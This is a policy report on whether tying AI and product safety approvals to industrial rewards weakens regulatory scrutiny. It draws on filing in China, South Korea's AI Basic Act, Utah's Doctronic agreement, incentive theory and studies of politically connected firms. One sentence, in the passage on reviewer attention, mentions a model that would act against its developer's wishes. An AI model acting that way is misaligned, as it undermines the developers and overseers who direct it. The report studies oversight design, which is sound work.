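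Guangdong goes further. *Guangdong Already Has 164 Filed Large Models* (Li, 2026) reports that in July the provincial cyberspace office hosted a launch event where 32 companies collected their certificates. A manager at the robot maker UBTech told the Nandu institute that the province had turned filing from a regulatory procedure into a public service. A joint laboratory has helped companies prepare since September 2025, and filings sped up noticeably after it opened. By September 2026 the province had 195 models on the national list.

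The news service Nanfang+, in *Guangdong Has Filed 195 Large Models* (2026), reports that the laboratory has built a testing system with about a million questions. Companies use it to check themselves, and officials use it to verify filings and inspect models after launch. That could improve safety, because developers find faults early and officials can rerun the same tests later. But if companies can practice on the questions that decide the result, officials learn less from a pass about how the model will behave with other questions.

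Local offices have more reason to forward a weak application than to hold it back. Forwarding it carries little risk for the office, since the CAC will check the file again, whereas holding it back lowers a number that the mayor cites in speeches and may deprive a local company of its prize. But a chatbot that embarrassed the Communist Party would reflect badly on the office that forwarded it, so local officials probably have little room to be lax about political content. They may have more room on risks that the central government watches less closely.

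The central decision is a real check, because the CAC has no stake in which city's companies succeed. It evaluates the model itself, and Chongqing pays only after the CAC has agreed, so the city cannot approve a company and then reward it for the approval. But this check has limits:

- **Caseload.** One of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a thorough review for high-risk models only. It has far more applications now.
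- **The CAC's own aims.** Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline filing and lower companies' compliance costs. The CAC may not care whether Chongqing beats Fuzhou, but it does care about the industry.
- **Apps on the local register.** These never reach the CAC, yet Fuzhou pays for them. The risk is smaller than it sounds, because the underlying model has already passed the central review and the province, not the city, decides on registration.

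Most of the evidence on China therefore concerns the design of the review. The exception is the 2024 interviews, in which interviewees described officials sending models back repeatedly, which an office that only stamped forms would not do. But those interviews are more than two years old, and Bit Wise's sources contradicted each other on whether provincial offices ran tests or just passed on documents. Nobody has shown that a prize led an office to forward a weaker model. Fujian province would be a good place to look, because Fuzhou pays for filings and Quanzhou does not, while the same provincial office handles both cities' applications. If that office published how many rounds of review each model needed, researchers could see whether the two cities' companies get different treatment.

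### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has no equivalent to the Chinese filing. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets companies launch without a government evaluation but imposes duties on them. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the law covers high-impact AI, the safety of the most capable models and transparency in generative AI. Its full title, as given in the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), includes both the "Development of Artificial Intelligence" and the "Establishment of Trust".

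South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT writes the detailed rules under the AI act, investigates breaches and imposes fines, but it is also responsible for the industry's growth. The legal publisher Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that the ministry says its priority is industrial growth rather than punishing companies. The government also renamed the law's central committee from the "National AI Committee" to the "National AI Strategy Committee". *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an openly critical article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets this as a move from oversight towards economic growth.

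This arrangement gives companies time. The ministry has put off fines for at least a year, and the US International Trade Administration notes that the ministry will also defer investigations except in exceptional cases. IAPP quotes the ministry's own documents as seeking an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Enforcement in the first year has therefore been deliberately minimal. Even afterwards, the penalties will be light for large companies. Companies that fail to label AI-generated content can be fined up to 30 million won, or $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. For a foreign company with a trillion won in revenue, which the law considers large enough to need a representative in Korea, the maximum fine would be 0.003% of revenue.

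One innocent explanation for the delay is that it would have been unfair to fine companies for breaking rules they had barely had time to read. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* was open for comment until 22 December 2025, one month before the law took effect, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the preparations insufficient. A ministry with no interest in promoting AI might also have granted a grace period, but it would probably have kept its power to investigate in ordinary cases, which would have let it learn about problems without punishing anyone.

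The Korean delay also differs from a bargain because every company benefits and none has to build or invest anything in return. The available evidence covers the design of Korean oversight, with almost none yet on its quality, which can't be tested until the ministry starts investigating, in 2027 at the earliest.

### Utah's relief agreements

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in July 2024, is part of the state's Department of Commerce. It can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which relax certain rules for one company for a limited time. Government Technology describes the programme as a way to clear regulatory hurdles and support Utah companies that use AI. The terms can include compensation for users, time for the company to correct a breach before facing a penalty, and civil fines, according to *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, published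 by the legal news service JD Supra. The first agreements went to ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Its main conditions are these:

- The agreement lasts 12 months. The parties are Doctronic, the AI office and the state's licensing division, according to the text that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published.
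- The AI may renew medicines for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, but only if a licensed professional prescribed them before. A renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days, as the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* explains.
- In the first phase doctors review the AI's work.

Before the launch in January 2026, Doctronic said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 99% and 91% figures measure different things, and a doctor's disagreement does not mean that the renewal would have harmed the patient. The sample was also small,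 and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own.

Members of the state's medical licensing board told Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) that the pilot had blindsided them. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and the pilot continued. The board is not neutral either, because doctors have a commercial interest in patients coming to see them. But its members had the most clinical knowledge of anyone in the state government, and the agreement went ahead without their advice.

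A longer review before launch might have settled whether the AI should see health records from a patient's regular doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed that requirement in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, four months after the launch. The office compared the benefits of access with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription, which is a fair comparison because many doctors also work from incomplete records.

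There is no sign that Doctronic promised Utah investment or jobs in return for the relief. The concern in Utah is about who judges the agreement. Margaret Busse heads the Department of Commerce, which contains both the AI office and the licensing division, and she praised the agreement in the department's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* for balancing innovation with consumer safety.

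Utah has still disclosed more than China or South Korea. Outsiders can read the contract, the board's objections and some results. Those results concern the product, though, and give little evidence of how carefully the state examined it before signing. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI office has begun an independent review of the pilot's data. The review will be independent of Doctronic, but the office running it also signed the agreement.

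## Why might a reward change what a safety reviewer decides?

An industrial reward can change a safety decision if the reviewer's office wants what the approval brings, such as a factory, a lower price or good news for the minister, even without a bribe or an order from above. Research by economists and legal scholars on how incentives affect officials with several duties shows why the worry about bundling is reasonable, but it also contains decent arguments for bundling.

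### How a reward lowers the bar

A small model shows the basic effect. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. A regulator has to approve or refuse a product that it thinks is safe with probability p. A safe product brings the public a benefit B, an unsafe one does harm H, and a refusal brings neither. Approval also brings an industrial gain R whether or not the product turns out to be safe, because the factory opens either way. The regulator approves when

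pB + R > (1 − p)H

Rearranging this gives the approval threshold, the probability of safety above which the regulator approves:

p = (H − R) / (B + H)

With B = 10, H = 90 and no reward, the threshold is 0.90. A reward of 20 lowers it to 0.70. Among products that only just pass, 1 in 10 is unsafe without the reward and 3 in 10 are unsafe with it.

With a lower threshold, the regulator also needs less evidence to approve a product. Suppose the regulator initially thinks a product is as likely to be safe as not, and each test the product passes doubles the odds that it is safe. The product then needs four passes to clear a threshold of 0.90 but only two to clear 0.70.

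This isn't automatically a mistake, since 0.70 is the right threshold by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning if the factory really is worth 20 to the public. But a government can usually pay for a factory with a subsidy and leave the safety threshold unchanged. The people an unsafe product hurts also rarely live in the town that gets the factory. And officials may value the factory above its worth to the public, since they get credit when it opens.

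Officials can also be too cautious. Because overcautious refusals seldom make headlines the way harmful approvals do, a regulator might act as if the harm were 190 instead of 90. Its threshold would then be 0.95, and a reward of 10 would bring it back to 0.90. A small reward could therefore correct excessive caution, although nobody knows how to set one that precisely.

### How a reward changes the incentive to investigate

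The calculation so far takes the regulator's knowledge as given, but regulators choose how much to find out. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, argues that public law scholars have neglected this choice. Learning takes time and effort, and how much officials put in depends on the institution around them. He also points out that rules that get officials to use information well may not get them to gather it.

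Imagine a perfect test, one that shows for certain whether the product is safe. Its value to the regulator depends on what the regulator would have done without it:

- If it would have refused, the test is worth p(B + R), because it lets the regulator approve a safe product and collect the reward.
- If it would have approved, the test is worth (1 − p)(H − R), because it prevents the harm from an unsafe product but loses the reward.

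For a product with an 85% chance of being safe, the numbers work out as follows.

| Reward R | Approval threshold | Decision without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Refuse | 8.5 |
| 5 | 0.85 | Undecided | 12.75 |
| 20 | 0.70 | Approve | 10.5 |
| 60 | 0.30 | Approve | 4.5 |
| 90 | 0 | Approve | 0 |

A small reward makes the regulator more willing to investigate, but a large one removes its reason to. Suppose the test costs the regulator 10 in staff time and delay. With no reward, it refuses the product without testing it. With a reward of 5 or 20, it runs the test. With a reward of 60, it approves the product untested, and there is a 15% chance that an unsafe product reaches the market. Real tests are sometimes wrong, which makes them less valuable, but the incentive to test still rises and then falls as the reward grows.

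The result also depends on how safe the regulator thinks the product is at the start. If it thinks the product is 95% likely to be safe, any reward reduces the value of the test, which falls from 4.5 with no reward to 3.5 with a reward of 20. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the value rises until the reward reaches 40. A modest reward might therefore lead the regulator to look more closely at an unknown company's product and less closely at a trusted company's. Governments probably give many of their rewards to trusted companies.

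### Why attention moves to what people can count

A reviewer has many tasks and limited hours, but the model treats the regulator as one person making a single calculation. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard analysis of how rewards affect the way people divide their effort among tasks. It uses the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expect to make teachers neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

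In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed wage plus bonuses for measured results. The worker's effort costs the same whichever task it goes to. With two tasks, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the bonuses and C is the cost of total effort. If α₁ is larger than α₂, the worker gives all the effort to the first task. An employer who needs both tasks done, but can measure only one, may therefore do best with a fixed wage and no bonuses, as long as people do some work without them. More generally, the harder it is to measure a task, the weaker the bonuses should be on anything that competes with it for attention.

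Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing rewards for the tasks that compete with it. This applies to bundling because jobs, investment and approval dates are easy to count, whereas a question that a reviewer failed to ask usually leaves no trace. Since a government can't easily reward careful review, the best it can do may be to keep industrial rewards away from the reviewers.

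Civil servants rarely get bonuses, but the prospect of promotion may still affect their decisions. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, says that their formal incentives are weak and should be, because much of what governments want is hard to measure and most agencies have no competitor to compare them with. But he argues that careers matter at least as much in government as in business, and that an official who hopes for promotion may find it unrewarding to balance two goals, even if the law requires it.

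Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, model officials who work hard partly to show others how able they are. Pursuing several missions at once weakens this career incentive, and specialising strengthens it. The incentive weakens further when outsiders don't know which missions an agency is really pursuing, so a hidden industrial aim should do more harm than an announced one. Officials with several missions put less effort into their work overall, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model attention shifts from one task to another.

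The law professor Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies these ideas to US agencies. He concludes that an agency will tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. Safety is often such a goal. US law, for example, directs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to encourage both the development and the safety of civil aviation. Congress and the president can make one goal more pressing than another without bonuses, by cutting a budget, holding an unpleasant hearing or removing an appointee.

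Biber's most important point is that officials can neglect the less visible goal without regulatory capture, laziness or bad faith. Officials who sincerely want both goals will still drift towards the one their superiors can see. This account fits Carrigan's finding that US regulators that also run non-regulatory programmes meet their goals less often on average.

The same drift can happen within safety work. Carrigan and Poole report that the US workplace safety agency has traditionally spent much more time on accidents than on long-term illness, because accidents are easier to identify. Reviewers of AI models could make a similar choice under pressure, because it is easier to score a model's hacking ability on a benchmark than to judge whether the model would act against its developer's wishes.

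Biber also considers whether agencies can solve the problem by learning to measure the neglected goal. He thinks many won't, because of habit and their staff's professional outlook, and because some goals may never be easy to measure. Better tests for AI would help with the difficulty of measurement, but not with an agency that doesn't want to use them.

### Splitting the work between agencies

When two tasks compete for attention, one remedy is to give them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easiest tasks to measure in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. Applied to bundling, this means that an investment office can have strong incentives to meet job targets, provided that the safety reviewers don't have those targets.

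Another reason for separation is to prevent secret deals. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, assume that regulators may collude with the company they oversee. They show that splitting regulatory tasks and monitoring between several regulators can limit each one's ability to make harmful deals. When each regulator has only part of the information, none of them knows exactly how much the company gains from keeping information hidden, which makes an efficient side deal harder. The result holds when regulators offer only deals that the company would accept whatever it is hiding.

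Inspection can also be split over time, with one body checking a company before an accident and another afterwards. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, study a company that saves money by neglecting safety and may bribe an inspector to hide it. Large bribes are disproportionately hard to conceal, so the company prefers to spread its payments over many situations. It can do that with a single inspector, but a second one who arrives after an accident can expose both the neglect and the earlier deal, so the company can safely bribe the first only in cases the second won't examine. Separate inspectors are therefore harder to capture, and investigations after accidents become more likely.

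Before Canada created a separate board to investigate air accidents, its Department of Transport set safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated crashes.

These theories mostly describe a company corrupting an official, so they fit less well when the government itself wants the approval. Splitting the work between two agencies gives little protection if both report to the minister who wants the factory. Hiriart and colleagues do observe, though, that a regulator that can't pay a company may offer it lax future standards as an imperfect substitute for money, and this fits bundling well. If a government rewards investment this way, the burden doesn't appear in any budget because it falls on the people exposed to the extra risk.

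### The case for bundling

Biber, like Holmstrom and Milgrom, warns against bundling tasks that compete. But the same work also offers the strongest theoretical point in favour of bundling, which is that the same people should do both tasks when doing one makes the other easier. So the disagreement over bundling is largely about whether promoting an industry makes it easier or harder to oversee.

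Agencies that split closely related work can fail to coordinate. Carrigan and Poole describe how this happened before 1982, when two US agencies shared responsibility for offshore oil and gas. Critics blamed the failure for the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in government revenue each year. A company that wants to build an AI data centre or a reactor may likewise need land, power, finance and several permits, and a single office can stop one of these from holding up the others. This is a good argument for shared timetables and paperwork, but a weaker one for letting that office make the safety decision.

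**Information.** An official who works with an industry every day may understand it better than one who sees only its applications. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, made this argument to Congress in 2010, saying that running monetary policy made the Fed better at supervising banks, and vice versa. Critics replied that monetary policy had caused the Fed to neglect supervision before the financial crisis. Bernanke was defending his own institution, but the idea is plausible. For instance, a ministry that helps pay for a developer's computing power may learn about a new model long before a regulator sees a finished version.

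More information helps only if it reaches the reviewers undistorted. Tirole sees capture largely as a problem of information, because officials know more than their superiors and can slant what they report. An official with an investment target may know a product's flaws well and have a reason to play them down.

Rewards can give the state leverage, because a company that wants something from the state may accept safety conditions that the law doesn't impose. Suppose a product has a 92% chance of being safe and the legal threshold is 90%, so the regulator can't demand more. The government then offers support worth 15 if the company spends 4 on safety work that raises the chance to 98%. The company gains 11, and if an unsafe product would cause harm of 90, the expected harm falls from 7.2 to 1.8. Where nobody has the legal power to block a product, as with most AI models in the United States,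 contracts and subsidies may be the state's main source of influence.

In this example, the company earns its support by doing safety work and the regulator gains nothing from approving the product, so the approval threshold doesn't change. A reward can also be designed so that the government loses the industrial gain if the product turns out to be unsafe. A large reward then no longer removes the reason to test. For the product with an 85% chance of being safe, a perfect test is worth 13.5 whether the reward is 20 or 200. The threshold still falls, but only to 0.75 with a reward of 20. A government that owned shares in an AI developer would be partly in this position, since it would also lose money if a model caused a disaster.

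A government has the most leverage over companies that depend on it more than it depends on them. A start-up that wants a grant will probably accept extra tests. A government whose industrial strategy depends on one of three leading developers is less able to insist on such tests, and may end up making concessions itself.

### Why it is harder to take back a prize

A regulator often learns the most about a product after it goes on sale. If the approval was a reward, the company may by then have built its plant or cut its prices in return, and the government would lose the benefits it bargained for if it withdrew the approval. Withdrawal would also look like a broken promise, which would make other companies less willing to invest in reliance on future promises.

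Suppose that in the model, the reward of 20 continues as long as the product stays on sale, and withdrawing it would cause a further loss of 15 from job cuts, compensation and embarrassment. The government then approves the product if its chance of being safe is above 0.70, but withdraws it only if that chance falls below 0.55. If a product was approved at 0.72 and an incident lowered the estimate to 0.60, it would stay on the market, even though the government would refuse an identical new application. Withdrawing any product does some harm because customers come to rely on it, and bundling adds to that harm.

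The reviewers may also be poorly placed to notice the problem. According to Carrigan and Poole, the FDA built its reputation on approving new drugs and paid much less attention to drugs already on sale. A bundled deal gives an agency one more reason not to look for problems, because finding them would reflect badly on the officials who signed it.

Tirole identifies a conflict between keeping promises and correcting mistakes. Limits on how far a government can bind its successors have a drawback, but they let a later government undo a bad policy, including one that a captured predecessor adopted. Industrial bargains need to bind later governments, because companies build factories only if they trust the deal to last. The US action against Anthropic's Fable 5 doesn't show that withdrawing a reward is easy, since nobody had given Anthropic that release as a reward.

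A state that pays its support in instalments also has leverage, because it can hold back the next one until the company repairs a fault. This may be quicker than a legal fight over the permission, but it only works if officials are willing to delay the factory too.

### What each side should expect to see

Both sides have a coherent theory, so the question is which effects occur in practice and how large they are. The theories imply different results, which researchers could check.

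| What to check | If rewards weaken scrutiny | If bundling is harmless or helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per application | Fewer for rewarded products, especially when the reward is large | As many as for similar products, or more |
| Products that only just passed | Rewarded ones turn out to be unsafe more often | Rewarded and unrewarded ones do equally well |
| What reviewers spend time on | More time on risks that are easy to score | No change |
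| Conditions in the deal | Mostly jobs, prices and investment | Safety duties beyond the law, which officials enforce |
| Response to bad news | Slower withdrawal after the same evidence | Equally fast withdrawal, or quicker repairs |
| Effect of a separate safety body | Rewarded and unrewarded products get more similar treatment | More delay and duplication, with no gain in safety |

Products that barely passed review best show where the regulator set its threshold. The average record of approved products is a poor guide to the threshold because governments may choose strong products to reward. If the required probability that a product is safe has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, the weakest approved products should fail about three times as often. Researchers would need the reviewers' assessments to identify those products, and agencies seldom publish these assessments.

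The number of tests is easier to find, but also easier to misread. An increase in testing under a scheme with small rewards fits both views, because a small reward can raise a regulator's incentive to investigate. That increase would be weak evidence about a scheme with much larger rewards, even one run by the same agency.

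## Do politically connected firms get lighter safety enforcement?

Most studies find that they do. Companies with ties to politicians tend to face fewer or smaller penalties than similar companies without them, and in China workers at connected companies also die more often. The size of the effect varies a lot, and the US study with the strongest design finds a small one. These studies all concern private ties, such as a campaign donation or a former mayor running the company. Nobody has yet tracked enough products approved as a reward to compare them with others, so private ties offer the closest large-scale evidence on what happens when officials have a reason to go easy on a company.

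### Deaths at connected Chinese companies

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers every publicly traded Chinese company in nine dangerous industries, including coal mining, chemicals, metal smelting and construction, from 2008 to 2013. Fisman and Wang started in 2008 because companies had faced little penalty for concealing deaths until stricter reporting rules took effect that year. The share of companies reporting at least one death then rose eightfold. They took deaths from company reports and government accident records, and searched newspapers to fill the gaps. They found 1,332 deaths in 1,475 company-years (one company observed for one year).

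A company counted as connected if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's home city, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. This definition left out lower-ranking former officials, who would not necessarily outrank the safety regulators. More than 90% of the connected executives came from city governments. Local safety boards do most of the enforcement in China and may depend on local officials, so a former mayor is well placed to influence them.

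Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, against 0.024 at the others, or 3.5 times as many. Part of that gap comes from differences between the companies, because connected ones are larger, more often state-owned and more common in construction and coal. The preferred estimate adjusts for industry, province, year, sales, profitability and state ownership. It leaves a gap of about 0.05 deaths per 1,000 workers, so the death rate at connected companies is two to three times that at unconnected ones, depending on which companies the sample includes. At a company with 10,000 workers, that is one extra death every two years. (A 2013 draft by Fisman and Wang put the ratio at five, but the published estimate replaces it.)

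The most convincing comparison is between different years at the same company. A company may have a former mayor in charge for two years and nobody comparable for the next three. The gap in death rates is about as large in this comparison, and industry and location can't explain it because a company rarely changes either.

Companies might hide deaths, so Fisman and Wang also looked at accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal. Unconnected companies had such an accident in 2.7% of years, and connected companies had one more than three times as often. Connected companies are probably better at hiding deaths, in which case the true gap is wider than the measured one.

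### Before and after an accident

Chinese companies do not have to disclose safety violations, so Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of major ones. Among companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period, they found this pattern:

| | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Major violation reported, years without a death | 0% | 4.6% |
| Major violation reported, years with a death | 16% | 15.8% |

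Connections seem to keep inspectors away, but only until someone dies. The top row is based on small numbers, and a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in nine even if connections made no difference. Pollution fines are firmer evidence of lighter enforcement. Authorities fined the same group of companies in 7.1% of their connected years and 17.0% of their unconnected years, although that gap also shrinks after adjusting for industry, province and year.

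Investors behaved as if a fatal accident ended a company's protection. Over the next 30 trading days, connected companies' shares fell by more than 8% relative to those of unconnected companies, which barely moved. Connected companies are normally more profitable, but this advantage disappeared in the year after an accident. A connected company had a 64% chance of still having a connected executive a year later if nobody had died, and a 45% chance if someone had.

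Connected companies' return on assets was about one percentage point higher than that of other companies, and saving on safety could plausibly account for a good part of the difference. The government requires construction companies to set aside 2% of project costs for safety, and chemical companies set aside about 0.7% of revenue on average. Executives risked little by cutting these costs. In 26 cases a company lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, and in 19 of them the executive moved to another senior job in business.

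### When promotion depended on safety

Until 2004, China evaluated and promoted provincial officials on economic growth. Starting in 2005, provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which denied promotion to safety regulators and other local officials whose area missed its safety target. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had adopted such rules.

In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at others. NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015) presents these falls as the effect of the rules, but they are only before-and-after averages, and the death rate across the whole sample fell by about 70% between 2008 and 2013. The gap between connected and unconnected companies is better evidence. Without the rules, connected companies had about 0.08 more deaths per 1,000 workers. With the rules,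 the gap was close to zero, and it remained so when Fisman and Wang compared companies within the same province and year.

Provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that relied heavily on coal were more likely to, so Fisman and Wang call the result suggestive. Officials who faced a limit on deaths also had a reason to underreport them. Even so, the result supports the theory that officials neglect whatever their superiors don't reward. The companies still employed former mayors, but these connections apparently did much less to weaken safety enforcement once accidents hurt regulators' own careers.

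Pollution did not count towards the safety targets. In provinces with the rules, connected companies' rate of pollution fines was about 15 percentage points below that of unconnected companies, while in other provinces there was almost no difference. Fisman and Wang suggest that companies redirected their influence from safety inspectors to environmental ones. The estimate is less certain when they compare years within the same company, but it is a reason to avoid fixing the incentives for only one kind of risk.

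### Local control of coal mines

In March 1998 China's central government gave the provinces control of its most important state-owned coal mines, along with the mines' taxes and safety supervision. Beijing took back the supervision in February 2001. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) used both changes to test whether mines become more dangerous when officials and managers can collude more easily.

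Coal mine death rates rose under local control, and they rose more in provinces where the vice-governor in charge of safety was a native. Jia and Nie treat this larger rise as a sign that officials and managers could trust each other enough to make illegal deals. According to their 2011 draft, which covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005, local control added deaths equal to about half the average rate of roughly 2.5 per million tons of coal. During the years of local control, the death rate was about twice as high in provinces with a native vice-governor.

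The comparison between native and non-native vice-governors is the stronger part of the study. Every province gained control at the same time, so anything else that happened to Chinese mining between 1998 and 2000 could explain the general rise in death rates. Such events would not easily explain why native vice-governors made a large difference in those years but none before or after. Higher output doesn't explain the rise, since death rates tended to be lower where production was higher.

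Jia and Nie's sample is small, and one exceptionally high death rate, in Zhejiang in 1998, exaggerates the raw pattern. The result holds without it, but the statistical evidence is weaker when the calculation allows for correlation between a province's results in different years. Jia and Nie also infer the collusion rather than observe it. A vice-governor who grew up in the province might tolerate dangerous mines to protect local jobs and taxes, without taking a bribe. On that reading, the study comes close to describing bundling, because the same government judged the mines' safety and received their taxes.

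### Enforcement in the United States

American companies mostly form political ties through lobbying and campaign donations, which are legal within limits. Comparing donors with other companies is not very informative because the two groups differ in many ways. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, avoid this problem by studying companies that donated to candidates in congressional races decided by under five percentage points. Luck decides many of these races, so the companies whose candidates won should otherwise resemble those whose candidates lost.

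The data cover enforcement of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, across 4,805 company-years from 1980 to 2010. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated companies equally often whether the candidates they supported in close races won or lost, and air monitors near their plants showed no clear difference in pollution. But companies whose candidates won received fewer penalties and smaller fines. When the share of a company's close-race candidates who won was 32 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its total fines were about 4.4% lower. Going from no winners to all winners would therefore cut fines by about 13%.

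The effect is modest, but it follows the pattern one would expect from political pressure. It was larger when the winning politician was senior or sat on a committee that oversees or funds the EPA, and when the company was a major donor or had its headquarters in the politician's state. Companies' penalties rose when politicians they had supported lost office.

The leniency also appeared late in the process. The EPA opened as many investigations of connected companies as of others but decided their cases more leniently, so comparing only the number of investigations would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, counting tests and meetings in an approval scheme would miss any leniency in how officials used the results.

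Heitz and colleagues report the effect for ties to Republicans but not for ties to Democrats. However, the two estimates for fines are almost the same size, and the one for Democrats is less certain. González and You find a clearer difference at the state level, in EPA lawsuits from 1998 to 2021. State environmental agencies were less likely to join a suit if the defendant had donated to Republican state legislators, but donations to Democrats showed no such pattern. Suits that a state joined ended in higher penalties.

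The largest effects come from finance, which provides evidence about regulators in general but not about physical safety. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert (2018) found, in data on all US commercial and savings banks, that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement against banks that lobbied. These banks also took more risk and performed worse than others.

*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, was less likely to act against companies with long-term political ties and imposed lower penalties when it did. According to International Business Times, the data covered more than 7,300 cases from 1996 to 2006 in which companies had corrected their published accounts. This sample is a sensible starting point because every company in it had already admitted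 an error. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment news site, reports that donations and lobbying could cut enforcement by half.

Not every study finds leniency. Heese, Khan and Ramanna studied an earlier stage of the SEC's work, the letters in which its staff question a company's filings. Politically connected companies received more of these letters, and the reviews behind them went deeper. If politicians were protecting connected companies, those companies should have received fewer letters, as Audit Analytics' *Is the SEC Captured* explains. The finding does not necessarily contradict Correia, because staff can ask a connected company hard questions and their seniors can still decide not to prosecute it. Together with the EPA results, it suggests that ordinary staff work is harder to influence than the final decision.

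The study closest to product approval, *Regulatory Balancing Acts* by Grandy, Andrus and colleagues, examined lobbying and FDA approval of medical devices. In data on 225 companies, a recent recall in the least serious category changed the relationship between lobbying and approval times by a factor of about 1.4, towards slower approval. This pattern is hard to interpret. The FDA may not want to seem to favour a company whose product has just failed, but that worry should be greatest after recalls in the most serious category, and those made no clear difference.

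### What could mislead

Violation records depend on both what a company did and how hard officials looked. If connected companies broke the rules twice as often but inspectors were a quarter as likely to catch each breach, official records would show half as many violations at connected companies, making them look safer. Deaths are a better measure because they are harder to hide, which is why the Chinese studies are valuable. For pollution, Heitz and colleagues used air monitors up to two miles from each plant. The monitors are hard for a company to manipulate but also pick up pollution from elsewhere, so the study could have missed a small rise in emissions.

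Connected executives are most common in construction and coal mining, which have more deaths anyway. Fisman and Wang adjust for industry, and most of the raw gap in death rates remains. But construction workers are usually contractors rather than formal employees, so a construction company's deaths may include people missing from its worker count. If connected builders rely more on contractors than other builders do, their death rate will look too high even after this adjustment. Construction accounted for only 243 of the 1,332 deaths, though, and the gap appears in most of the other industries too.

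Companies choose whether to seek political ties, and trouble gives them a reason to. *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that about half of SEC investigations involve companies that lobby, more than double the share of all companies that lobby. A comparison that ignored companies' reasons for lobbying might conclude that lobbying attracts investigations. This bias makes connected companies look more heavily punished, so studies that still find leniency may understate it.

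In studies of deaths, the same kind of choice can exaggerate the harm. A company about to start more dangerous work might first hire a former mayor to deal with the consequences, and even a comparison of the same company over time would then make the hire look like the cause of the danger. Fisman and Wang reply that investors would have expected accidents at such a company, so its shares should have fallen less after one, but they fell more. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because shares may also fall if investors expect the former mayor to leave and the company to lose connections that helped it get loans and contracts.

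Connected executives could also just be bad managers. If so, their companies would probably be less profitable, and they are more profitable.

Firms can use lobbying to give regulators accurate information. A well-run bank may lobby to show supervisors that it has its risks under control, and they would then be right to leave it alone. Lambert's finding that lobbying banks are riskier counts against this explanation, but according to the Cato Institute's brief on the study, it is hard to rule out that information plays a part. Lenient treatment of the connected Chinese companies is harder to justify this way, because their workers died at a higher rate.

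### From private ties to official rewards

These studies mostly concern inspections and penalties for companies already in business. Fisman and Wang mention that a mine or chemical plant needs dozens of official approvals and that connections can speed these up, but they did not measure that step. The evidence for weaker scrutiny before approval is therefore indirect.

Regulators' careers and budgets should also influence safety scrutiny when deployment approvals are used to reward industry. Connections mattered less in China where regulators' promotion depended on safety, and more in the United States where the politician had a say over the EPA's money. The influence is probably stronger when the reward is official policy, because the minister who wants the factory may also control the reviewers' budget and appoint their chief, while a former mayor has to rely on old friendships.

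The biggest difference between bundling and private ties is openness, which could make bundling either safer or more dangerous. When a government announces its criteria, rivals can complain, journalists can check who benefited and courts may be able to review the decision. The coal mine study offers slight evidence that publicity helps. In its 2011 draft, death rates were lower in provinces that published more newspapers per person, but this result was no longer significant in comparisons within one vice-governor's term.

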